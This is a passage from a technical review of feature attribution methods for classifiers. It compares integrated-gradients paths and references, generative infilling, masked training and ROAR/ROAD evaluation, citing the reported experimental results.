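Kavak and Wachinger give a small example with f = x₁·x₂, a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁. On the straight line, both features equal t, so each gets an attribution of 0.5, the integral of t from 0 to 1. If x₁ moves to 1 before x₂ starts, x₂ is 0 while x₁ moves, so x₁ gets 0. When x₂ moves, x₁ is already 1, so x₂ gets 1.

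The total is 1 either way, because completeness holds on every path. Changing the path can only shift credit between features, and only when they interact. If f were x₁ + x₂, every path would give each feature a credit of 1. Changing the reference, by contrast, changes f(x′) and therefore the total to be divided.

There are two common arguments against the straight line. One is that the faded images lie off the data manifold, where the gradients may be unreliable. The other is that the class score rises steeply early in the fade and then levels off, as *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a photograph of a dog. The rest of the path adds mostly noise to the map.

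People seem to prefer gradients that follow the manifold. In a user study in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), participants judged the part of an attribution that points along the manifold to be more structured than the part that points away from it. This result is evidence only about how the maps look.

### Five ways to generate a path

Manifold Integrated Gradients, a method by Zaher and colleagues, uses a VAE to encode the reference and the photograph, then searches for the path between the two codes along which the decoded image changes least in total. On photographs of pets, slightly altering the input changed its maps much less than those of integrated gradients (0.17 against 0.87 on a measure of the largest change). Its maps also resisted attacks that imperceptibly alter a photograph to produce a misleading map, but those attacks targeted integrated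 gradients, and one designed for the new path might work better. Zaher and colleagues also trained their classifiers on images that the VAE had reconstructed, so the images along the VAE's path are closer to these classifiers' training data than to an ordinary classifier's.

MA-GIG also works with a VAE's codes, but its path depends on the classifier too. It builds on *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which at each step moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, for example the lowest 10%, to keep the path away from steep, noisy regions. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, apply this rule to the entries of the code and decode the result after each step. They compared eight methods on three classifiers and three datasets, scoring each map by its insertion score minus its deletion score. MA-GIG scored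 best in eight of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset.

*Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024), by Lei, Li and colleagues, uses a classifier-guided diffusion model to move from noise toward the photograph, aiming to keep the intermediate images closer to the training data. However, Kavak and Wachinger point out that the published algorithm averages the gradients without multiplying them by how far each pixel moved. For f(x) = x, with a reference of 0 and an input of 0.5, it returns 1 instead of 0.5, which violates completeness. The path also isn't guaranteed to end at the photograph.

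Diffusion Integrated Gradients uses a diffusion model to generate the path. Kim, Lee and Choi (2026) train the model on random paths from a stick-breaking process, which splits each feature's total change into steps of random size, so that some features change early and others late. A guidance term then steers the model towards paths that should score well. They report that the method matches or outperforms earlier path methods. Kavak and Wachinger object that the guidance was trained on nearly the same score that the tests used. In the published results, the method keeps 96–99% of the best score with the guidance turned off. Averaging over many paths helps much more than guidance and doesn't require a diffusion model.

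Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use it to choose a flow from noise to photographs that minimizes the average squared speed of the moving images. They approximate this flow with a neural network, run it backwards from a photograph to find a matching noise image, and add up the classifier's gradients on the way forward again. Retraining the network on its own pairs of noise and photographs, a step called Reflow, made the maps more consistent across three training runs, raising their structural similarity from 0.716 to 0.911. On a dataset of small photographs, the method's deletion score was 0.456, compared with 0.670 for integrated gradients. On a dataset of faces, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.184 and 0.188.

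### Is it the path or the reference?

Most of these gains are hard to interpret because the diffusion and transport methods change the reference as well as the path. They start from noise, whereas the standard method starts from black. Sarpong and Commey list the reference and the path as separate choices behind an attribution, and Kavak and Wachinger write the distinction into the formula for the path:

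$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x + \xi_t$$

The first two terms give the straight line from the reference to the photograph. The last term, ξ_t, is the path's deviation from that line, and it is zero at both ends. A method can therefore change the reference, the deviation, or both.

Optimal transport moves each noise image to its paired photograph in a straight line at constant speed. If the transport problem were solved exactly, ξ_t would be zero, and the method would reduce to integrated gradients from the paired noise image. Zhang and colleagues agree. Their paths curve only because the network doesn't find the exact solution.

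A lower transport cost doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation either. If the image moves along the same straight line but starts slowly and speeds up, covering a fraction t² of the distance by time t, the cost rises by a third but every pixel keeps the same score.

Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of their own, on a subset of the small photographs, that separates the two choices:

| Reference | Path | Deletion, black fill | Deletion, blur fill | Insertion |
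|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | straight | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Noise found by the flow | learned | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Noise found by the flow | straight | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. With the reference held fixed, straightening the path improved both deletion scores but made the insertion score very slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the curved path has no consistent advantage and credit the reference that the flow selects. But they didn't try a randomly chosen noise image as the reference, so the test doesn't show whether selecting the reference with a flow matters.

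### Removing one ingredient at a time

Kavak and Wachinger ran that missing comparison on a much larger scale. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers, all correctly classified, and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They compared 15 attribution methods on nine measures. Five of these, including deletion and insertion, test whether the attribution scores match changes in the prediction when pixels are replaced. Three test whether the highest scores fall on the object, and one tests whether the map changes when computed for a different class.

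The last measure detects maps that only look good. Guided backpropagation placed its highest-scoring pixel on the object in 84% of the photographs, but its maps for two different classes had an average similarity of 0.98. The maps mostly showed the object's outline, whichever class they were supposed to explain.

To generate paths, the researchers used PixelDiT, a flow model whose paths are fairly straight, and an older OpenAI diffusion model whose paths curve more. They ran each model backwards from the photograph to noise, as Zhang and colleagues had, and then simplified the method in stages:

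1. Keep the noise image that the generator found, but replace the learned path with a straight line.
2. Keep the straight line, but shuffle the noise images so that each photograph gets one found for another photograph.
3. Drop the generator, and draw a straight line from a single image of random Gaussian noise, with its values cut off at the limits of the pixel range.

Another experiment tested whether averaging over references works better than averaging over paths. It compared straight lines from 16 random noise images with 16 stick-breaking paths from one noise image.

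Each comparison consists of 48 statistical tests per generator. Six measures apply to all six combinations of dataset and classifier. The other three, which measure object localization, apply to only four combinations because the flower photographs have no outlines to compare with.

| Simpler version against the original | Generator | Better | No difference detected | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
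| Straight line against learned path | diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| | flow | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Shuffled noise image against the photograph's own | diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| | flow | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Random noise and straight line against the full method | diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| | flow | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| 16 references against 16 paths | none | 40 | 7 | 1 |

Straightening the diffusion model's paths clearly helped, but some of the improvement may come from the procedure. Because the generator works at a different resolution from the classifiers, Kavak and Wachinger had to resize every image along the learned path. They also had to cut off values outside the pixel range. A straight line needs these adjustments only at its starting point. A strongly curved path also needs more steps for an accurate sum, and both versions used about 100.

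The results for the flow model are less one-sided than the paper's conclusion that curved paths are unnecessary. On the five measures that replace pixels, the straight line never did significantly better and did worse in 11 of 30 tests. Six of these 11 were on one measure, which tests whether groups of pixels with higher scores also affect the prediction more. The straight line's ten wins were on measures that don't replace pixels, including all six tests of whether the map depends on the class. Deletion scores were nearly the same, 0.136 for the learned path and 0.137 for the straight line, so it would be hard to justify training or running a generator for that difference. Still, a good flow path seems to carry a little information that the straight line lacks.

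Across both generators, shuffled references did better in 33 of 96 tests and worse in only 7, and they improved the deletion score in all 12 settings. This result is more surprising, because a noise image found for one photograph should match it better than one found for another. Perhaps a photograph's own noise image keeps a faint trace of it, which would make the image a less neutral starting point, but the experiment doesn't test this.

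Kavak and Wachinger say the shuffling result refutes Zhang and colleagues' case for matched references. This slightly overstates the result, because they tested two existing generators but not a flow that had been through Reflow, which is supposed to bring the pairs closer to the optimal ones. Still, anyone who defends matched references now has to show that they work better than shuffled ones.

### How much comes from averaging?

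The average scores show where the improvement comes from. The last column measures how similar the maps for the correct class are to those for a random other class, so lower is better there too.

| Reference and path | Deletion | Insertion | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, straight | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| Diffusion model's noise, learned path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.613 |
| Flow model's noise, learned path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
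| One random noise image, straight | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| One random noise image, 16 stick-breaking paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.545 |
| 16 random noise images, straight | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

Averaging over 16 noise images, which Kavak and Wachinger call Expected Gaussian Integrated Gradients, gave the best overall result. It ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two, excluding a few older methods that ran on only one of the classifiers.

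However, the winner averages 16 maps while each generative method produces only one, so comparing its deletion score of 0.090 with their 0.136 and 0.156 exaggerates the generators' disadvantage. The fair comparison is with a single noise image, which scored 0.127, still better than both generative methods but by much less. Nobody averaged 16 of the flow model's paths, for instance from slightly different noise images, which would probably have improved its score too.

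Averaging over paths gives about three quarters of the gain in deletion that averaging over references gives, so most of that gain comes from averaging itself. The choice between paths and references matters more for the class comparison, where averaging over 16 references lowered the similarity from 0.527 to 0.400 and averaging over 16 paths did not lower it.

One of the nine measures replaces random sets of about 5% of the pixel values and correlates each set's total score with the drop in the prediction. The best method, which uses sixteen noise references, reached a correlation of 0.207, compared with 0.074 for the flow model and 0.024 for a black reference. This is a large relative improvement, but the scores are still only weakly related to how the prediction changes when a small random set of pixels is replaced.

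The averaging also requires more computation. Each of the 16 lines takes 100 steps, so a map requires about 1,600 gradient computations instead of 100. The flow model requires only about 100, plus 200 runs of a large generator to find the path.

### Does the test favour noise?

All five measures that replace pixels use the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey. The random noise is also mid-grey on average. The winning method and the test therefore represent missing pixels in similar ways, which could give the method an advantage.

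For example, in a photograph of a black dog on a pale pavement, a black reference gives the dog's coat no credit. The deletion test turns the coat grey, which changes the prediction, so the map scores worse for leaving the coat out. If the test painted pixels black instead, deleting the coat would change nothing and the map's score wouldn't suffer. Kavak and Wachinger chose the average colour to avoid matching the black reference. That is sensible, but it doesn't make the test neutral between black and noise, and the gap between 0.264 and 0.127 might well be smaller with another fill.

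The comparisons with generative paths are more reliable. A straight line and a learned path that start from the same noise image represent a missing pixel in the same way, so the fill gives neither an obvious advantage. The generators' noise is also similar to random noise. Zhang and colleagues' small test used black and blurred fills, and the straight line again had slightly better deletion scores than the learned path.

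On the four of the nine measures that don't replace any pixels, a single random noise image was significantly better than the full generative methods in 26 of 36 tests and never significantly worse. The choice of fill can't explain this result. General doubts about deletion scores apply to all of these methods and aren't a reason to prefer a curved path.

### Paths through a VAE, and inpainted references

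Kavak and Wachinger did not test methods that use a VAE, and their criticisms of Denoising Diffusion Path and Diffusion Integrated Gradients rest on the published formulas and results, not on new runs. The MA-GIG paper fills part of the gap, because Kim and colleagues also tested two simpler VAE methods. These are the insertion scores minus the deletion scores for one classifier, ResNet18, where higher is better:

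| Method | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Straight line between VAE codes | 0.360 | 0.170 | 0.133 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.349 | 0.167 | 0.152 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.254 |
| MA-GIG | 0.464 | 0.239 | 0.271 |

A straight line between the VAE's codes scored below ordinary integrated gradients in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, and Manifold Integrated Gradients did so in eight, so following a VAE's manifold was evidently not enough to beat the ordinary method. Zaher and colleagues had reported strong results. The results perhaps differ because the classifiers here had not been trained on the VAE's reconstructions, although the measures were different too.

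MA-GIG is the best remaining evidence for a generative path. It beat Guided Integrated Gradients, which applies the same rule directly to pixels, in all nine combinations. VAEs that reconstructed images better did not reliably give better maps. Of four VAEs tested with ResNet18 on ImageNet, the one with the lowest reconstruction error had the worst attribution score. Kim and colleagues suggest that how well the VAE suits the classifier's images matters more. Their comparison omits the most important competitor, a straight path averaged over random noise references, and scores from the two papers can't be compared directly.

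A curved path may be useful without a generative model. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a standard matrix decomposition to break the difference between the reference and the photograph into simple patterns, then add the largest first. They report cleaner maps than earlier path methods, with almost no extra computation. They also warn that their path is optimal only in how much of the picture it reveals at each stage, which doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

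We can learn little about FIDO from these results. Its inpainter doesn't draw a path, and in Kavak and Wachinger's terms it is closer to a choice of reference. In their shuffling test, they found no benefit from matching a noise image to the photograph, but noise is very different from a plausible picture of the same lawn without the dog. They allow that generative models may be valuable when an explanation needs a realistic alternative like this.

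Such a picture could serve as the reference for integrated gradients. On a straight line from the empty lawn to the original photograph, only the pixels in the filled region would change, so every other pixel would get a score of zero. The scores of the dog's pixels would add up to the whole difference in the class score between the two images. The images in between would look like double exposures, and the result would depend on how well the inpainter had removed the dog. Kavak and Wachinger's experiments did not include a reference of this kind.

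## Training a classifier to accept missing parts

An inpainter makes a partly hidden image look more like the classifier's training data. The main alternative is to include partly hidden images in the training data. Once a classifier has been trained on thousands of photographs with black patches, images with such patches are no longer out of distribution. This method needs no generative model, but it requires a new or altered classifier, so the explanation may not describe the classifier people actually use.

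### How masked training works

Masked training adds a few steps to the ordinary procedure. For each batch of examples:

1. Copy every example.
2. For each copy, choose at random how much to hide and which parts.
3. Put the same marker, such as a black patch or a special mask word, in place of every hidden part.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together, with the original labels.

Some copies keep the label "dog" although the dog is hidden. This looks like a mistake, but it teaches the classifier how unsure to be. Suppose many training photographs look alike outside the hidden patch, and 84% of them have the label "dog". If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of q, its average loss on the masked copies is

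$$-0.84 \log q - 0.16 \log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at q = 0.84. With enough data, the classifier therefore learns p(c | x_∖r), the probability of the class given the visible part. Inpainting methods estimate nearly the same quantity by averaging over fills.

Inpainting methods average the outputs of an existing classifier, whereas masked training creates a new one. Suppose two regions always match, and the old classifier used only the left one. When masking hides the left region during training, the new classifier can reduce its loss by using the right one. The right region then deserves some credit for the new classifier's predictions, but none for the old classifier's.

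### Explanations that depend on the starting weights

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to hiding features because the size of the resulting change in the prediction depends on chance factors in training. They reject the more common objection, that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the odd input changed the prediction. For a single trained model, they argue, the cause is clear, because replacing the features changed the prediction.

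Hase and colleagues give an example using BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask marker. Every explanation depends on the classifier's output when the marker is the only input, and no example in the fine-tuning data determines that output. To use invented numbers, the probability of "positive" for the marker might be 0.9 with one set of random starting weights and 0.2 with another. The importance of a word is the drop in probability when the marker replaces it, so a word with a probability of 0.95 would have an importance of 0.05 or 0.75. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

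The argument is good, but they did not measure how much explanations vary between random starts. The example probably also overstates the problem, since BERT's original training included the marker. A developer debugging a particular model may well want to know about its accidental responses.

Their remedy is masked training, in which the classifier learns from texts that keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of their words. They tested it by hiding random words and checking whether the model still classified the text correctly. For BERT on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, masked training reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between ways of hiding words. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, ranging from no loss on one to 1.5 points on the worst.

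Masked training also makes it harder for a search to exploit a model's strange responses. Hase and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random subsets of each SNLI text's words, each containing at most half the words, and kept the best for each model. The ordinary model's confidence was 1.5 points higher on its best subsets than on the full texts. The masked-trained model's confidence was 15.4 points lower, which is more believable with so many words missing. The difference between the models was much smaller on the other datasets.

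Random training masks still differ from the masks that an explanation method picks. Training on the method's own masks would reduce this difference, but it could take 1,000 times as many model runs. A limited attempt at such training produced models that seemed less robust than those trained on random masks.

### Filling in words with a language model

Generative infilling works for text as well. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use BERT as the inpainter. They score one word at a time, so the method is closer to Zintgraf and colleagues' sliding window than to FIDO's search:

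1. Replace the word with the mask marker, and run BERT to get a probability for each of the 30,000 or so entries in its vocabulary.
2. Discard candidates with a probability below 0.00001.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and run the classifier.
4. Average the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds for the original sentence.

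Because the vocabulary is finite, this comes close to computing the full sum over everything the gap might have contained. That sum is impossible to compute for a patch of pixels.

In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding marker lowers this to 0.890, a fall of 2.5 in base-2 log-odds, which is large for a comma. Replacing the comma with "a", one of BERT's candidates, gives 0.977. Another candidate, "not", gives 0.457, but BERT assigns it a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by 0.001.

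Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with BERT's fills and 0.175 with padding. Kim and colleagues also report a better deletion score (0.497 against 0.528), but that test favours their method because it replaces words with BERT's suggestions.

Hase and colleagues got much worse results with language-model fills. When the classifier hadn't been trained on masked inputs, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best alternative, which was either the mask marker or blocking the model's attention to the hidden words. But they hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, and BERT predicts missing words poorly when most of a sentence is gone. Kim and colleagues stopped their deletion test at 20% for this reason.

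The comparison was also uneven. For every other way of hiding words, the prediction was a majority vote over ten random masks, but language-model fills were so slow that only one mask was used. When each mask hides half the words, about one word in a thousand is hidden in all ten, so the vote used far more of the text. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure here, because a fluent fill can turn "great" into "dull", and the classifier should then change its answer. Language-model fills look reasonable for a word or a short phrase, but nobody has shown that they work when most of the text is hidden.

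### Vision transformers that skip patches

A ResNet slides filters over a complete grid of pixels, so any missing pixels must be filled in. A vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its attention layers combine information from all the tokens and accept any number of them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) therefore delete the tokens of the hidden patches and run the network on the rest.

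They compared this with blacking out patches for a ResNet, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When parts of a flatworm picture were hidden, the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the mask, while the transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". Across the whole set, once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new labels were mostly unrelated to its original ones.

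This ruins LIME's maps for the ResNet. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, the maps agreed on the most important patches hardly more than random maps would. Hiding the patches that LIME ranked highest also changed the ResNet's predictions no faster than hiding random ones. For the transformer, LIME's own ranking clearly beat a random one. (Its maps were also identical for every colour, but that proves nothing, since deleting a token involves no colour.)

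Part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. With blacked-out patches, it still did much better than the ResNet, though not as well as with deleted tokens.

Masked training repaired the ResNet and made its LIME rankings better than random, but it barely changed the transformer. Jain and colleagues conclude that transformers don't need it. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found that this holds only while most of the image is visible. With more than a quarter of the patches missing, an ordinary transformer's outputs drifted increasingly far from those for the full image, and fine-tuning on masked images reduced the drift. Accuracy followed a similar pattern. It isn't clear why the two papers disagree, though their main tests used different datasets and transformers of different sizes.

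Deleting tokens is also hard to combine with methods that find a mask by gradient descent, because a token is either deleted or kept. For text, Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying the attention weights by the mask and rescaling them. They sampled nearly binary masks much as FIDO does, so a search like FIDO's can run without an inpainter. Their search did worse than random search on all five datasets in the main comparison, but it had only 1,000 model runs per explanation, compared with FIDO's 9,600.

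### A copy that imitates the classifier

If the classifier is already in use, one can leave it alone and train a copy to handle missing parts. Covert and colleagues fine-tune a copy g of the classifier f by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\Vert\,g(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

x_S is the image with only the patches in S visible. D_KL measures how far the copy's class probabilities are from the original's, and is 0 when they are the same. For each image, the program picks a random number of visible patches between 0 and 196, then picks which ones. The targets are the original classifier's outputs on full images, so training needs no labels.

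Like Frye and colleagues' direct network for tables, the copy learns the classifier's average output given the visible part, which is the on-manifold value.

Covert and colleagues then trained another transformer to output Shapley values for all 196 patches in a single pass. A standard sampling method needed about 120,000 model runs per image to match its accuracy. The transformer's deletion score was 0.691 on ten ImageNet classes, against 0.779 for the best of ten other methods, and 0.307 against 0.537 on X-rays of bones. It had an advantage in these tests because the fine-tuned copy supplied the predictions for both training and testing it. But it also came first in a related test that used a separately trained network.

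A copy can miss rare faults in the original classifier that an auditor would want to find. Suppose the original classifier calls every X-ray with a certain hospital's stamp "abnormal", and the stamp appears on one training image in 5,000. The copy may never learn this, and its map would then leave out the stamp. An auditor could instead use an inpainter to remove the stamp and run the original classifier on the result.

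### Language models, and a cheaper correction

The mismatch disappears if the deployed model is the one trained with masks. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, this way on 16 classification datasets. They left half of each batch intact and masked the other half at rates from 0% to 100%, so the training data included texts missing one word and texts with almost nothing left. Methods that score words by hiding them became consistently more faithful. A statistical test checks whether the masked texts are still out of distribution for the model, though passing it can't prove that they are in distribution.

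Most large language models predict the next token and have no marker for a missing one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, Guide Labs' eight-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. It learned by restoring masked tokens, so the marker was part of its training from the start. An input token's score is how much the output's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) falls when the marker replaces that token. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A model trained with masking from the start can therefore be fairly capable, although benchmark scores don't test the attributions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out that later fine-tuning on complete texts could also make a model lose its ability to handle the marker.

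Leaving the model frozen and correcting its outputs takes much less compute. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan where blacking out irrelevant patches changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", though the tumour was still visible. The paper's method, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the complete one. This works best with a separate W and b for each fraction of the input that is hidden.

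On medical images, texts and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, including with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. But the measure of bias only compares how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If the model originally predicted "tumor" for half the scans, choosing the label of every masked scan by coin flip would score perfectly. The improvement in LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans is better evidence. Sridhar and colleagues compared MCal with mean-colour fills but not with an inpainter, so it isn't clear whether MCal or an inpainter would give better maps. MCal adjusts only the network's outputs, so it can't recover evidence that the network failed to detect.

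### Which one to use

Masked training is the best choice for a team that is still building a classifier and expects to explain many of its predictions. For text, it lowers accuracy by less than a point on average, and the explanations describe the model that people will use. For images, a vision transformer gives much of the benefit without extra training if most of the image stays visible.

Masked training takes less computing time than generating fills only when there are many inputs to explain. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics cards to train a ResNet-50. LaMa added 8 milliseconds per fill to LIME, and at that rate 80 card-hours would cover the fills for about 36,000 LIME maps or 3,750 runs of FIDO. The comparison is rough because the cards differ, and fine-tuning an existing network would take less time than training one.

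A fine-tuned copy of the classifier suits someone who can't change the deployed one but needs Shapley values for thousands of similar images. Computing these values requires predictions on images with very few patches visible, where an ordinary classifier is least reliable.

A generative model is usually better for auditing a finished classifier on a handful of images, because every score comes from the classifier itself and the auditor can look at the fills. It also suits questions about a particular replacement, such as healthy tissue in place of a tumour, because a mask marker can only stand for "unknown".

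## Checking whether an explanation is right

Attribution methods often give different explanations for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Attribution maps are usually compared with a deletion test, which blanks out each map's highest-ranked pixels, but the altered images are as unlike the classifier's training images as an image with a grey patch is.

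In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and accuracy fell mostly because the original network had not been trained on such images.

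A deletion test only has to rank maps, so strange images matter more when some maps produce stranger ones than others. A map that scatters its highest scores over the whole picture may produce stranger images than one that marks a compact region. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image, often produces scattered maps. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the resulting strange images are why tests that delete, blur or average pixels rank SmoothGrad first for networks such as ResNet.

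### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("RemOve And Retrain"), which makes the altered images familiar by training on them:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
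4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Lower accuracy means the map was better at identifying the pixels that carry the information. On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

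ROAR's main weakness is that it measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, not the one that the maps explain. The difference matters in an artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to justify the test, where only four of 16 features contained information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top. When they removed features in this order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

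However, the original model did use those 12 features. All 16 contained the same random disturbance in different amounts, and a least-squares model fitted to all of them uses the 12 to help cancel it out of the other four. Removing the 12 damaged that model, but a retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the four alone. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is lost with the pixels, which can differ from how much the original network relied on them. The difference between on-manifold and off-manifold Shapley values is similar.

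Duplicate evidence, such as a second dog in an image, is another problem, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and look for a sudden drop in accuracy as more of the input is removed.

### The shape of the mask can reveal the class

Retraining also creates a problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR greys it out. The retrained network can then predict the side from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a very poor score despite being right.

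The leak is large in real photographs too. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. With the masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD ("RemOve And Debias"), fills in the missing pixels in a way that makes the mask hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages. To check the fill, Rong and colleagues trained a small network to predict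 which pixels were original. The network made almost no mistakes when the missing pixels were filled with a fixed colour, and far more with the noisy fill.

A reliable test should rank attribution methods similarly whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important. These are the rank correlations for eight methods on CIFAR-10:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy fill |
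|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings once the fill was less conspicuous, so ROAD skips it. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. The evidence from larger photographs is weaker. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, the noisy fill made the two removal orders agree more when the model was retrained, but slightly less when it wasn't, as in ROAD.

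The fill also changed how the methods ranked. Of four versions of integrated gradients, the one using SmoothGrad ranked last when the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour. With the noisy fill, it ranked first in both removal orders. The leak may therefore explain part of SmoothGrad's poor result in ROAR, although Hooker and colleagues used different photographs.

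Rong and colleagues also tried a GAN, whose fills were the hardest to detect. However, it added new patterns to a dog's body and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. They recommend the simpler fill, which is reasonable for a test that has to run on thousands of images at every mask size.

### Blurry maps score better

Even with an inconspicuous fill, the shape of a mask affects the score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, even though neither mask depends on the network.

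Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before scoring them. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

An example from Song and colleagues shows that a map can lose all its information about the model and score better on ROAR. Two features are each a coin toss, and the label equals x₁. The map is (2, 1) if the model relies on x₁ and (1, 2) if it relies on x₂. ROAR removes the feature with the higher score and retrains the model, so when the model relies on x₂, x₁ remains and still reveals the label. If both maps are replaced with (3, 2.9), ROAR always removes x₁, and the retrained model does no better than chance. This gives the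 best possible ROAR score, even though the map is the same whichever feature the model uses.

The argument about blurring is less conclusive. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it can still make the map more accurate. Averaging ten noisy thermometer readings also adds no information, but it gives a better estimate of the temperature. Scattered missing pixels are also easy to restore from their neighbours, so low scores for removing them are partly justified. The result for the random rectangle is harder to justify. A fair test would compare each map with equally blurry random masks, and Song and colleagues recommend at least reporting how blurry the maps are.

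### Scoring a map with the fill that made it

Using a generative model in the test avoids blank pixels but can make the test circular. FIDO-CA won a pixel-replacement test that used the same GAN that FIDO-CA uses to fill in pixels. Chang and colleagues reply that FIDO's local and VAE versions also beat the heuristic fills.

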